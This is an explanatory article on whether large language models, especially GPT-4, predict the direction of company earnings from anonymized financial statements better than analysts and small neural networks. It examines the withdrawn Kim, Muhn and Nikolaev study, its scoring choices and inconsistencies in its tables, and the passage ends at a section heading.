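# Can Large Language Models Predict Earnings and Stock Returns from Financial Statements Better than Analysts and Small Neural Networks?

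## Financial statements, analysts' forecasts and what counts as a predictive signal

Financial statement analysis uses a company's published accounts to judge its financial health and likely profit. Stock analysts do this for a living, and accounting researchers have tried to do it with statistical models since at least the 1980s. Since 2023, other researchers have given the task to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word and can then follow written instructions. In the best-known result, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) reported in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted the direction of company earnings more accurately than analysts, but they withdrew the paper from the preprint server arXiv in February 2025. The value of such a result to an investor depends on which quantity the model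 predicted and how much of that information share prices already reflected.

### A set of accounts

Most of these studies use two financial statements. The income statement covers a period, usually a year, and subtracts costs from revenue to give profit. The balance sheet shows the company's position on a single day. It lists assets (what the company owns or is owed by customers) on one side, and liabilities (what it owes) and shareholders' equity on the other. Equity is what remains for the owners after subtracting liabilities from assets, so the two sides always match. Here are both statements for an invented company, Alder Kettles, which has two million shares.

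| Income statement | $ million | Balance sheet | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 50 | Current assets (cash, unpaid customer bills, unsold kettles) | 18 |
| Cost of making the kettles | −30 | Factory and machines | 22 |
| Other operating costs | −14 | Total assets | 40 |
| Operating income | 6 | Current liabilities (due within a year) | 12 |
| Interest | −1 | Long-term debt | 10 |
| Tax | −1 | Shareholders' equity | 18 |
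| Net income | 4 | Total liabilities and equity | 40 |

Alder's net income of $4 million divided by its two million shares gives earnings per share (EPS) of $2.00. Totals such as net income are hard to compare across companies of different sizes, so analysts turn them into ratios. Operating margin is operating income divided by revenue. Alder's is 6/50, or 12%, so it keeps 12 cents of each dollar of sales after the costs of running the business. Asset turnover is revenue divided by total assets, here 50/40 = 1.25, or $1.25 of sales a year for each dollar of assets. The current ratio is current assets divided by current liabilities, here 18/12 = 1.5, so Alder should be able to pay everything due within the year without selling long-term assets such as its factory.

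Multiplying Alder's margin by its turnover gives its return on assets before interest and tax, which is 15%. Accountants call this breakdown DuPont analysis. A grocer with a margin of 3% and a turnover of 5 earns the same 15%. A 3% margin is ordinary for the grocer but would be alarming at Alder, and a forecasting method that scores each ratio separately and adds up the scores will miss that difference.

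Profit can be measured in two ways. GAAP earnings follow the official US accounting rules (generally accepted accounting principles). Street earnings are the adjusted figure that analysts forecast, which leaves out items they regard as temporary. Suppose $1.5 million of Alder's operating costs came from closing a warehouse. With tax at 20%, net income without that charge would have been $5.2 million, so street EPS is $2.60, compared with GAAP EPS of $2.00. If the next year is identical except that no warehouse closes, GAAP EPS rises by 30% and street EPS stays the same. A researcher who scores analysts against GAAP earnings is therefore testing them against a number they did not forecast. *A re-examination of analysts' superiority over time-series forecasts of annual earnings* (Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues, 2010) avoids this problem because it uses both forecasts and realized earnings from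 I/B/E/S, a database that records earnings on the analysts' definition.

### Analysts and their biases

Sell-side analysts work for brokers and investment banks, and publish earnings forecasts and stock recommendations for their firms' clients. According to Kim and colleagues, analysts typically look for notable trends in the line items of a company's accounts, compute ratios, and combine the findings to form an expectation of future earnings. They also know things about the industry, the economy and the company's managers that are not in the accounts.

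Data providers combine individual forecasts into a consensus, which is their median or mean. If three analysts expect Alder's street EPS next year to be $2.80, $3.00 and $3.50, the median is $3.00 and the mean is $3.10. The date of the consensus matters at least as much as the choice of average. Forecasts made in the month after the annual accounts come out are based on roughly the same information as a model given those accounts would have, whereas forecasts made ten months later also reflect most of a year's news.

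Analysts' long-range earnings forecasts tend to be too optimistic. Bradshaw and colleagues found that the median forecast from 1983 to 2008 was higher than actual earnings, and that the gap grew with the forecast horizon. Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2022), in *Man vs. Machine Learning*, found the same upward bias when they compared analysts' forecasts with a statistical benchmark. Companies with the most inflated forecasts later had lower stock returns, and their managers were more likely to issue new shares. Managers would benefit from exploiting the optimism, but the association with share issuance does not prove that they do.

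Analysts also rely on the recent past. *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, describes a model that Bianchi, Lee, Ludvigson and Ma trained on economic and market data. The model forecast from 2005 to 2023 using only the information available at each date, and its forecasts of corporate earnings growth were 63% more accurate than the median analyst's. During the 2008 financial crisis, survey forecasters followed recent trends and made little use of warning signs in credit and Treasury markets.

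Close to the earnings announcement, analysts' forecasts shift from optimism to pessimism. The American Accounting Association's *In revising their forecasts of companies' current earnings, analysts accentuate the negative* (2019) reports this tendency in forecasts for the current quarter, in contrast to analysts' reputation for optimism. Companies contribute to this. *Why companies' earnings always seem to 'beat' consensus estimates* (Roberts, 2026) describes investor-relations staff nudging analysts toward targets low enough to beat. It also retells a story from 1990s Microsoft in which Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer high-fived on hearing that their gloomy presentation had frightened the analysts. The head of research at Zacks, which compiles consensus estimates, told Roberts that even analysts with a firm view of their own move it toward everyone else's because "there is safety in numbers".

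Analysts who herd are at least exposed to other people's work, but those covering small companies that only one or two analysts follow have little to compare with. Zhongjin Lu of the University of Georgia argues in the Terry College of Business' *Can AI beat your analyst?* that individual biases can affect forecasts more at these companies. *Expectations Matter* (Campbell, Ham and colleagues, 2026), which Lu co-wrote, found that analysts' errors are partly predictable from their own earlier errors, the level of earnings they forecast and the company's share price. A model can therefore beat analysts by correcting a known bias, without any particular insight into the business.

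### Why annual earnings changes are close to unpredictable

The simplest forecast of next year's earnings is this year's. Statisticians call a series for which no better forecast exists a random walk, and write it as

EPS(next year) = EPS(this year) + surprise,

where nothing known today helps to predict the surprise. A variant adds a constant drift, because profits tend to grow. Accounting researchers tested annual earnings against this model from the 1960s on, and by the late 1970s most of them accepted it as a good approximation, since more elaborate time-series models rarely did noticeably better.

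The approximation is reasonable because this year's profit already reflects Alder's factory, customers and prices. Profit changes mostly because of later events, such as a rival's new kettle or a jump in the price of steel, and this year's accounts can contain few hints of those. Any predictable part of the change is usually small compared with the unpredictable part.

Analysts have less of an advantage over a random walk than one might expect. In Fried and Givoly (1982), an early study that Bradshaw and colleagues review, analysts' forecasts missed actual earnings by 16.4% on average, compared with 20.3% for a random walk. That study covered large companies that many analysts followed. In Bradshaw and colleagues' own much wider sample, analysts' average advantage in the month of the announcement was 2.82% of the share price. The advantage shrank at longer horizons, and the random walk was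 clearly more accurate for earnings three years ahead. The sample excluded companies that had just made a loss, whose earnings the next year are harder to predict by either method.

Some earnings changes can still be predicted. Alder's warehouse closure, for example, lowered GAAP profit only once, so anyone who spots the charge can expect a rebound. *Modeling Sustainable Earnings and P/E Ratios with Financial Statement Analysis* describes how later research revised the view that earnings changes are close to unpredictable, after finding that individual lines of the accounts help predict them.

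### Predicting the direction, before language models

The study that opened this line of work is Ou and Penman (1989), in *Financial statement analysis and the prediction of stock returns*. They gave up on predicting the amount of next year's earnings and asked only for the direction, partly because extreme values are common in accounting data and can wreck an estimate in dollars. Their tool was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of accounting variables x into a probability of an increase:

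Pr = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)).

They began with 68 textbook-style variables and kept those that, tested individually, had a statistically significant link with earnings changes at the 10% level. They then put the remaining variables into one regression and dropped those that lost their significance. Finally, they removed the weak ones step by step until every variable left was significant. Their companion paper, *Accounting Measurement, Price-Earnings Ratio and the Information Content of Security Prices* (1989), explained that such a summary should work because it separates earnings that will recur from those due to temporary causes.

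With 68 candidate variables and a 10% threshold, about seven would pass the method's opening test by luck even if none had predictive value. The weighted sum also treats each variable's contribution as separate from the others, so it makes the mistake of judging Alder's margin and the grocer's by the same standard.

More than thirty years later, Chen, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Future Earnings Changes Using Machine Learning and Detailed Financial Data*, tried to improve on both the method and the limited data. US companies must attach a machine-readable tag to each number in their annual reports, including the footnotes. From 8,149 reports filed between 2012 and 2018, the researchers took 4,627 commonly used tags and recorded the current value, the previous year's value and the percentage change for each. This produced 13,881 variables, more than the number of companies in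 the sample.

An ordinary regression fails in that situation, so the researchers used decision trees. A tree sorts companies by a series of tests, such as whether EPS is above 0.5 and, if not, whether debt is below 70% of assets. Because the second test depends on the result of the first, a tree can learn that the same ratio means different things for different kinds of company. A single tree tends to fit noise in its training data, so they combined 500 to 2,000 trees, either by averaging trees grown on random samples of companies and variables (a random forest) or by growing small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones (gradient boosting). To forecast from the 2015 accounts, they trained on 2012 and 2013 and chose the settings on 2014. They then moved the whole window forward a year at a time until 2018.

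Their main score was the AUC, the probability that, given one randomly chosen company whose earnings rose and another whose earnings fell, a method ranks the first higher. Random guessing scores 50%. They also computed the one-year return from buying companies whose earnings were predicted to rise and selling short those whose earnings were predicted to fall, minus the return on companies of similar size.

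| Inputs | Method | AUC, % | Annual size-adjusted return, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,881 tagged variables | Random forest | 67.52 | 5.02 |
| 13,881 tagged variables | Gradient boosting | 67.54 | 6.57 |
| 65 of Ou and Penman's variables | Random forest | 66.63 | 4.67 |
| 65 of Ou and Penman's variables | Gradient boosting | 66.87 | 3.91 |
| 65 of Ou and Penman's variables | Logistic regression | 61.79 | 2.48 |
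| DuPont ratios | Logistic regression | 57.96 | 1.90 |
| Analysts' forecasts | Share predicting a rise | 65.09 | 3.38 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the regression with a random forest, which added almost five points of AUC using the same 65 variables. Adding the other 13,000 or so variables raised AUC by less than one point, a gain that was not significant at the 5% level. The lead over analysts is real but modest, and analysts were judged on a slightly different task from their own, since they forecast a figure for EPS and the researchers converted it into a prediction of up or down. The test period was also short, at four years.

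The share of cases that count as earnings increases depends on the definition. Like Ou and Penman, Chen and colleagues counted an increase only if EPS grew by more than its average growth over the previous four years. By that definition, 3,610 of their 8,149 cases (44%) were increases. If any rise in EPS counted, the number would be 5,418 (66%). A rule that always predicted a rise would then be right 66% of the time, so an accuracy figure means little without the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs anyway.

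### From earnings to prices

Reports on this research often fail to distinguish four targets: the direction of next year's earnings, the level of EPS, the stock's return, and its risk. A direction forecast ignores the size of the change, so a forecaster can be right about most companies and wrong about the few whose profits collapse. A forecaster who predicts direction well may also predict levels poorly. Chen and colleagues chose direction because earlier forecasts of the level from company characteristics were not substantially more accurate than a random walk. *Earnings prediction using machine learning* (Peng, 2025), a survey of work from 2019 to 2024, found the same preference across the field.

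The step from earnings to returns is harder, because the share price already reflects what investors expect. A stock's return is

R = (new price − old price + dividends) / old price.

To profit from a forecast, an investor has to be right about something the market has wrong. Suppose investors agree with the consensus that Alder's earnings per share will rise from $2.60 to $3.00, and they pay 15 times that forecast, or $45 a share. Alder then reports $2.80. Everyone who predicted a rise was right, but if investors still pay 15 times earnings, the price drops to $42 and shareholders lose almost 7%.

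Chen and colleagues' results show only a loose link between accuracy in forecasting earnings and investment returns. An investor with perfect foresight of the direction of every company's earnings would have made 12.97% a year on their measure, and a forecaster who is right about two times in three should expect a good deal less. On the tagged data, random forest and gradient boosting had practically identical AUCs, but their returns differed by about 1.5 percentage points. On the 65 older variables, gradient boosting had the higher AUC but the lower return. The strategy also did better when it was confined to stocks on which the model and the analysts disagreed, returning 6.40% instead of 5.02% with random forest and 7.01% instead of 6.57% with gradient boosting. This would be expected if prices already reflected much of what analysts believe.

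Researchers have long disputed how completely prices absorb public information. Bartram and Grinblatt (2016), in *Fundamental Analysis Works*, argue that if analysis of public accounts is profitable, prices cannot come from a rational, efficient market. They reported risk-adjusted returns of up to 9% a year from a simple valuation based on common accounting items. Campbell and colleagues found a milder inefficiency, in which share prices correct for most of analysts' predictable bias and the rest can take up to nine months to disappear. Holthausen and Larcker (1992), in *The prediction of stock returns using financial statement information*, used Ou and Penman's variables to predict the sign of returns directly, without first predicting earnings.

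Risk is a separate target, which researchers usually measure as volatility, the standard deviation of a stock's returns. When a drug company is awaiting the result of its only trial, its stock may double or halve in value, so one can confidently predict high volatility without knowing which way the price will move. Volatility also tends to persist from month to month, which makes it easier to forecast than returns. Correctly predicting a stock's volatility from an annual report is useful, but it isn't enough to show whether the stock is worth buying.

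The phrase "risk factor" has two unrelated meanings. In an annual report, risk factors are the company's own account of what could harm it, which US companies give under Item 1A. Alder might write that it depends on a single supplier of steel. In asset pricing, a risk factor, or return factor, is a characteristic shared by stocks whose returns move together. For example, small companies' shares tend to rise and fall together, whatever their annual reports contain. The best-known set of factors, from Fama and French, consists of the overall market, company size, the ratio of book value to market value, profitability and investment.

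Return factors matter for judging a strategy, because a portfolio of small, cheap companies may earn a high return without any skill in choosing them. Alpha is the average return left after subtracting what exposure to known factors would have earned. It is the constant α in the regression

r − r_f = α + β₁f₁ + … + βₖfₖ + ε,

where r is the portfolio's return, r_f the risk-free rate (in practice the yield on Treasury bills), the f's are the factors' returns and the β's measure the portfolio's exposure to them. The Sharpe ratio compares reward with variability:

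Sharpe ratio = average of (r − r_f) / standard deviation of (r − r_f).

Neither measure is needed to judge a ranking of stocks. For that, researchers use the rank information coefficient (RankIC), the correlation between the order in which a model ranked the stocks and the order in which they actually performed:

RankIC = correlation(rank of predicted returns, rank of realized returns).

RankIC is 1 if a model ranks stocks in the correct order, 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the outcome and −1 if its ranking is exactly backwards. A model that ranks four stocks correctly except for swapping the top two has a RankIC of 0.8.

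### Forecasts by a model that has read the future

These studies usually compare the LLM with a small neural network. Such a network multiplies its inputs by weights, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function and repeats this over a few layers. The researchers train it only on past accounting data, to predict one outcome. An LLM is also a neural network, but a much larger one. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable weights and learned from about 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Dong, Stratopoulos and Wang, 2024, *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance*). Nobody trained it specifically on earnings changes, so any skill it has with accounts comes from what it learned about business and accounting in general.

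That breadth creates a problem for testing. Chen and colleagues could train their trees only on data from years before the one being forecast. A researcher who uses a commercial LLM can't choose its training data, which may include anything published up to the model's knowledge cutoff. Dong and colleagues give September 2021 as the cutoff for the original GPT-4 and April 2023 for GPT-4 Turbo, the version that Kim and colleagues tested. A researcher who asks GPT-4 Turbo to predict from an airline's 2019 accounts whether its profit will fall in 2020 is using a model already trained on text about the pandemic.

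Lookahead bias is error that makes a forecast look good because the forecaster had information from after the forecast date. A language model's forecast can be biased this way even if the model does not recall the particular company, because knowing how airlines fared in 2020 is enough. The bias also affects any backtest that uses the forecasts, meaning a simulation of how a strategy would have done on past data. Kim and colleagues removed company names and dates from the accounts to guard against the bias, and other researchers have since tested how much models remember.

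## The test of GPT-4 on anonymized accounts

Kim and colleagues showed GPT-4 the balance sheet and income statement of one company at a time, without anything that named the company or the year, and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the following year. The model had no industry news, remarks from managers or share price. Unless it recognized the accounts, any skill had to come from reading the numbers. The first version of the study appeared in May 2024 on SSRN, an archive of social-science preprints. About a month later, the company Portrait Analytics wrote in *AI vs Humans* that the study had "created some waves".

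### Accounts without names or dates

The raw data came from Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts. The researchers used fiscal years 1968 to 2021 and kept companies whose fiscal year ended on December 31, with total assets above $1 million and a share price above $1. They dropped accounts in which the two sides of the balance sheet did not match. That left 150,678 sets of annual accounts from 15,401 US companies.

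Kim and colleagues used Compustat's standard format, which puts every company's accounts into the same set of lines. Each case had two years of balance sheets and three of income statements, as US reporting rules require, with the years labeled t, t − 1 and t − 2 instead of by date. A uniform format removes clues to a company's identity, since companies name and order the items in their accounts differently. It can also remove useful information, such as a company's description of a one-time charge.

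The outcome was the change in diluted EPS before extraordinary items. Diluted EPS is profit divided by the number of shares there would be if holders of stock options and convertible bonds turned them into shares. Any rise counted as an increase, whereas Ou and Penman, and later Chen and colleagues, had required a rise larger than the company's recent average. Under the simpler definition, earnings increased in 55.5% of company-years.

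The researchers used gpt-4-0125-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo from early 2024. They set its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word, to zero so that repeated runs would give much the same answer. They did not train it on any accounts. It also processed each case separately, so unlike a model trained for the task, it could not learn from its earlier mistakes.

### From the accounts to a forecast

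Kim and colleagues wrote two prompts. The simple one presented the statements and asked whether earnings would rise or fall. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to act as a financial analyst and work through stated steps before answering.

Alder Kettles can illustrate the steps. Suppose that in the previous year it had revenue of $46 million, spent $28 million on making kettles and $11 million on other operating costs, and was left with operating income of $7 million. A model following the prompt would then do roughly this:

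1. Describe notable changes in the accounts. Alder's revenue rose by 9%, but its other operating costs rose by 27%.
2. Compute financial ratios, stating each formula before working it out. Alder's operating margin fell from 7/46, or 15.2%, to 6/50, or 12%.
3. Interpret the ratios. Alder's overheads are growing faster than its sales.
4. Combine all this into a forecast of "increase" or "decrease", with the size of the change (large, moderate or small), a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a paragraph of reasons.

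The prompt let GPT-4 choose which ratios to compute. It referred most often to operating margin, and also commonly computed asset turnover, inventory turnover and the current ratio. In the one full answer the paper prints, GPT-4 predicted a moderate increase in earnings with a confidence of 0.7, and earnings did increase.

Working in this order can help because a language model writes its answer one word at a time, and each word depends on all the text before it. When the model writes the forecast, it can draw on the margins and interpretation it has already written, whereas with the simple prompt it has only the tables.

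In Alder's case the steps would probably lead to the wrong answer. The $14 million in other operating costs includes the one-time cost of closing the warehouse, so GAAP earnings are likely to rebound. An analyst who had read the footnotes would know about the one-time cost, but a model given only the $14 million total could not identify it.

### How GPT-4 and the analysts scored

For the comparison with analysts, the researchers used I/B/E/S forecasts, starting in 1983, and required at least three forecasts for each company. This excluded companies that only one or two analysts follow, where Lu expects individual biases to cause more error. These restrictions reduced the sample to 39,533 company-years, with median total assets about four times those in the full sample.

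| Forecaster | Accuracy, % | F1 score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's direction repeated | 49.11 | 53.02 |
| Analysts, forecasts from the first month | 52.71 | 54.48 |
| Analysts, after the first month and up to month three | 55.95 | 55.33 |
| Analysts, months four to six | 56.58 | 56.85 |
| Best-performing fifth of analysts, first month | 56.75 | 56.26 |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 52.33 | 54.52 |
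| GPT-4, chain-of-thought prompt | 60.35 | 60.90 |

GPT-4 with the chain-of-thought prompt beat the first-month analysts, who had the same accounts, by 7.6 percentage points. It also beat the forecasts from months four to six, although by then analysts had seen one or two quarterly reports from the year they were forecasting. (The paper gives 56.58% for these later forecasts in its text and 56.68% in its table of results.) GPT-4 beat the best-performing fifth of analysts by 3.6 points. The researchers identified this group by ranking analysts who had made at least five forecasts by their average error in the previous year.

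With the simple prompt, GPT-4 did no better than the first-month analysts. The steps added eight points, which account for its entire lead, so the result applies to GPT-4 with those particular instructions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which parts of the prompt produced the gain, and suggest testing them in different combinations.

Press reports misdescribed some of these scores. Accounting Today gave 49% as GPT-4's accuracy without chain-of-thought prompting, but that is the accuracy of predicting that earnings will move in the same direction as last year. SiliconANGLE (2024) wrote that GPT-4 had surpassed the 53% to 57% accuracy of most human analysts. Those numbers are the accuracy of the median analyst forecast at different dates, and they don't show how accurate individual analysts were.

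The F1 score in the table measures how well a forecaster identifies increases. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted increases that happened) and recall (the share of actual increases that the forecaster predicted):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correctly predicted increases, FP the number of predicted increases that did not happen and FN the number of increases that the forecaster missed. F1 is not independent of accuracy. If A is accuracy, p the share of cases with a predicted increase and a the share with an actual one, then

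F1 = (A + p + a − 1) / (p + a).

In the analyst sample, GPT-4 predicted an increase in 55.5% of cases, and earnings increased in 56.3%. Given these rates and its accuracy of 60.35%, its F1 score should be 64.5%, but the table reports 60.9%. The same calculation gives 56.3% for the first-month analysts, whose reported score is 54.5%. For GPT-4 on the full sample, the calculation matches the published score. Some of the numbers in the analyst comparison must therefore come from a different calculation or a different set of cases. GPT-4 would still be ahead with the corrected scores, but the discrepancies are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

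The researchers repeated the test with other models on a random 20% of the full sample. GPT-4's accuracy was 61.05%, compared with 59.15% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 52.29% for OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The poor result for GPT-3.5 suggests that the prompt helps a weaker model little. GPT-4 and Gemini gave opposite answers in only 1,808 of 30,135 cases, or 6%. Given their accuracies, both must have been wrong in roughly 37% of cases. Either the accounts were misleading in those cases or the two models interpret accounts in similar ways. Averaging their answers would not help much in either case.

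GPT-4's forecasts were slightly more accurate when it was more confident. It was right 62.44% of the time in the quarter of cases where it stated the most confidence, and 59.86% of the time in the quarter where it stated the least. The gap was wider when cases were ranked by the average probability the model had assigned to the words of its answer, with accuracy of 63.15% in the top quarter and 58.54% in the bottom one. Forecasts of a large change were also slightly more accurate than forecasts of a small change, at 62.03% and 60.22%.

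Accuracy varied much more from year to year, from 72.96% in 1972 to below 50% in 2009. It also declined by about 0.1 percentage points a year, and averaged 58.01% over the last ten years of the sample. The yearly figures are also inconsistent with the overall ones. GPT-4 is more accurate than the researchers' small neural network in each of the 54 years, but the network is slightly more accurate overall, at 60.45% to 60.31%. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the yearly accuracies, so both sets of figures can't be right if they cover the same cases.

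GPT-4's accuracy also depends on the choice of companies. It rose to 64% when Kim and colleagues limited the test to companies that Chen and colleagues had studied.

### Street forecasts scored against GAAP earnings

Like Chen and colleagues, the researchers had to turn analysts' EPS forecasts into directions. They took the median of the forecasts issued within a month of the earnings announcement. If it was above the street EPS of the year just ended, they recorded a prediction of "increase", and otherwise "decrease". They checked this prediction against the change in GAAP EPS.

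This procedure can mark a perfect forecast as wrong. Alder's street EPS was $2.60, but the warehouse closure reduced its GAAP EPS to $2.00. Suppose the median analyst expects street EPS to fall to $2.50 next year, and Alder earns exactly that. If it has no one-time costs that year, its GAAP EPS is also $2.50. The study would count the predicted decrease as an error because GAAP EPS rose from $2.00. GPT-4 does not face this problem because it is given GAAP accounts and asked to predict GAAP earnings.

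The mismatch can also work in the analysts' favor. If they had wrongly forecast $2.70, the study would have counted their "increase" as correct even though street earnings fell. In general, suppose that analysts predict the direction of street earnings correctly with probability q, and that street and GAAP earnings move in opposite directions in a share d of cases, regardless of whether the analysts are right. Their measured score is then

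q(1 − d) + (1 − q)d = q − d(2q − 1).

If d is 12%, a measured score of 52.7% corresponds to a true score of about 53.6%. On this assumption, the mismatch lowers the analysts' score by less than one point, mainly because the score is so close to 50% that there is little skill to hide. The reduction could be larger if the two measures tend to diverge when analysts know something useful, for instance after a one-time charge.

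Kim and colleagues defended the procedure by arguing that it favors analysts. They reported that analysts were slightly less accurate when their forecasts were scored against street earnings, and that street and GAAP earnings moved in the same direction in about 90% of cases. They also ran one check without the roughly 12% of cases in which the directions differed, and another without any company for which they had ever differed, which left about 42% of the cases. A further check dropped accounts that companies had later restated.

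| Sample | Analysts, % | GPT-4, % | Lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 52.71 | 60.35 | 7.6 |
| Street and GAAP earnings moved the same way | 53.15 | 60.15 | 7.0 |
| Companies whose two measures always moved the same way | 53.29 | 60.51 | 7.2 |
| Without materially restated accounts | 52.92 | 59.54 | 6.6 |

If these numbers are right, the choice of earnings measure explains little of GPT-4's lead. One weakness of the strictest check is that companies with few one-time items, or only a few years in the data, are more likely to pass it. The looser check has less of this weakness, and the result is nearly the same.

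Reducing a forecast to a direction may be the bigger handicap for the analysts. Median forecasts of $2.61 and $4.00 for Alder would both count as an increase, although an analyst who writes $2.61 is effectively predicting no change. An analyst could predict the amount very accurately and still score near 50% on companies whose earnings barely move.

The directions recorded for the analysts are also surprising. They predicted an increase in only 51.8% of cases, while earnings increased in 56.3%, so they would have scored higher by always saying "increase". Bradshaw and colleagues, using the same database for much of the same period, found that the median forecast was too high. The two findings are compatible if a few very large disappointments drove the average error. One-time charges may also contribute, because they lower GAAP earnings, which can then rebound, but not street earnings. Still,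 forecasters known for optimism should not often be too pessimistic about direction, which is reason enough to recompute their score.

### Where analysts lost less accuracy

The researchers estimated how the probability of a wrong forecast depended on a company's characteristics, comparing companies within the same industry and year. Some of their estimates, in percentage points, were as follows.

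| Characteristic | Increase in GPT-4's errors | Increase in first-month analysts' errors |
|---|---|---|
| The company reported a loss | 19.3 | 14.1 |
| Total assets were ten times smaller | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Earnings volatility was higher by 10% of total assets | 2.4 | 1.7 |

All the forecasts were less accurate for small, loss-making and volatile companies, but analysts' accuracy fell less. Kim and colleagues suggest that analysts can draw on information outside the accounts. For example, an analyst who follows a drug company may know that its loss came from the cost of a trial that has since ended, which the accounts may not show.

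These estimates do not show that analysts were more accurate than GPT-4 at such companies. A loss cuts GPT-4's average lead of 7.6 points by about five. Analysts would generally be more accurate only if a company were small or volatile as well as loss-making.

GPT-4's forecasts added the most to analysts' forecasts where analysts were likely to be biased. The researchers first predicted analysts' errors from company characteristics, then compared the quarter of cases with the largest predicted errors to the quarter with the smallest. In each group, they used both forecasts in one regression to predict whether earnings rose. The coefficient on a forecast measures how much more often earnings rose when that forecaster predicted an increase than when it predicted a decrease, with the other's forecast held fixed. Where the predicted errors were large, GPT-4's coefficient was 0.341 and the analysts'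 was 0.093. Where they were small, GPT-4's was 0.075 and the analysts' was 0.175. The pattern was similar when the researchers grouped companies by how much analysts disagreed.

Kim and colleagues concluded that the model and the analysts complement each other. Their main evidence was the same regression on the whole analyst sample. The coefficient was 0.182 when the regression included only GPT-4's forecast and 0.073 when it included only the analysts' first-month forecast. When it included both, the coefficients were 0.170 for GPT-4 and 0.110 for the analysts, so each forecast seemed to contain information that the other lacked.

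These four coefficients are not possible together. In an ordinary regression, a forecast's coefficient on its own is related to its coefficient alongside another forecast by

alone(analysts) = joint(analysts) + joint(GPT-4) × cov / var(analysts)

alone(GPT-4) = joint(GPT-4) + joint(analysts) × cov / var(GPT-4),

where var is the variance of a forecast and cov the covariance of the two, which is positive if they tend to agree and negative if they tend to disagree (after allowing for industry and year). The analysts' coefficient is smaller alone than jointly, so cov must be negative. GPT-4's coefficient is larger alone than jointly, so cov must be positive. The researchers list the same 37,736 company-years and the same controls for every version of the regression, which rules out a difference in samples if the table is correct. The same contradiction appears with the analysts' later forecasts.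 It is quite plausible that analysts and a language model know different things, but this regression can't be used to support the idea until someone recomputes it.

### Predicting from the model's written analysis

With the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4 wrote an analysis of each company as well as a forecast, and Kim and colleagues tested whether the analysis alone was informative. They used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to turn each analysis into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. They then trained a small neural network on the embeddings and earnings outcomes from the previous five years, and used it to predict whether earnings would rise or fall in the next year.

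| Inputs to the small neural network | Accuracy, % | AUC, % |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from the two statements | 60.12 | 59.13 |
| GPT-4's written analysis | 58.95 | 64.22 |
| Written analysis without the part on trends | 57.11 | 63.81 |
| Written analysis without the part on ratios | 55.65 | 61.89 |
| Written analysis without the final rationale | 58.88 | 64.16 |
| Written analysis and numbers together | 63.16 | 65.90 |

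GPT-4's text alone predicted direction almost as accurately as the accounts did. The discussion of ratios contained the most useful content, followed by the discussion of trends. The final paragraph, in which GPT-4 gave reasons for its forecast, added almost nothing to the other two.

The researchers inferred that the narrative is the source of GPT-4's predictive ability, citing a 94% correlation between the forecasts from the embeddings and GPT-4's own. But the correlation would probably be high even if the writing contributed nothing, because a discussion of falling margins and rising debt indicates what GPT-4 will forecast. The network may largely have learned to recover that forecast from the tone of the text. The text also repeats figures from the accounts, so it is not a separate source of information. The gap between the simple prompt and the chain-of-thought prompt is better evidence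 that working through the steps helps, because the researchers changed the instructions but used the same model and accounts.

Adding GPT-4's written analysis to the numbers in the accounts raised the network's accuracy by three points, even though GPT-4 had been given only those accounts. General business knowledge could explain the gain, if GPT-4 has learned what a combination of ratios usually means and the network's five years of training data had too few examples to learn it from. Memory of the actual outcomes could also explain it, if removing names and dates did not fully disguise the companies. The researchers tested for memory by asking GPT-4 to guess the company and year and by forecasting 2023 earnings, and concluded that memory did not explain the gain.

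### Withdrawal and the lack of a replication

Kim and colleagues posted the paper on arXiv on July 25, 2024 and revised it that November. Nikolaev withdrew it on February 20, 2025. A withdrawal on arXiv serves the same purpose as a journal's retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Mathematician withdraws preprint* (2022), but authors choose how much to explain, and earlier versions stay online with no notice of the withdrawal. Readers can therefore still see all the results above in the November 2024 version.

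Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) had also summarized the work for policymakers and finance professionals in a brief, *Large Language Models and the Future of Financial Analysis*. SUERF, an association of central bankers, regulators, academics and financial practitioners, published it in October 2024. The authors advised readers to treat language models as a complement to human analysts, and suggested that adding GPT-4's predictions to trading strategies could improve investment results. SUERF has since replaced the brief with an undated notice that describes it as "temporarily withdrawn for revision" at the author's request and likely to return when the revision is complete.

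Kim and colleagues have given no public reason for the arXiv withdrawal, and SUERF's notice does not identify what needs revising. There is no evidence that the withdrawal was related to the inconsistencies in the published tables. The paper's record on EconPapers, an index of economics research, linked to no journal version when it was updated in August 2025. On their project page at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Kim and colleagues describe GPT-4's advantage over the median analyst as one of their "current results".

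They did explain the withdrawal of a different paper. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023), by the same three researchers, had reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company disclosures explained stock market reactions better than the originals did. Nikolaev withdrew it in October 2025, noting that a co-author had tried to replicate its key results independently and had not obtained results that supported them. The note covers only that paper, so we can't assume that the earnings study failed in the same way, though it is fair to want a replication before relying on either. A third paper by the team, *From Transcripts to Insights* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023), which uses GPT-3.5 to measure corporate risks, had no withdrawal notice as of its March 2025 revision.

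No independent team appears to have published a replication with the same data, prompt and analyst comparison. *EDINET-Bench* (2025) also tests language models on financial statements, but its companies are Japanese and report under different accounting rules, so it can't confirm or refute the original results. A direct replication would need access to Compustat and I/B/E/S, which many business schools have. It should score the analysts against street earnings as well as GAAP earnings, and publish the individual forecasts so that others can recompute the tables. Testing a newer model as well would be useful, but the replication would still need the original model, because a better score from a newer one would not confirm GPT-4's reported 60% accuracy.

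## Comparison with simple rules and small trained models

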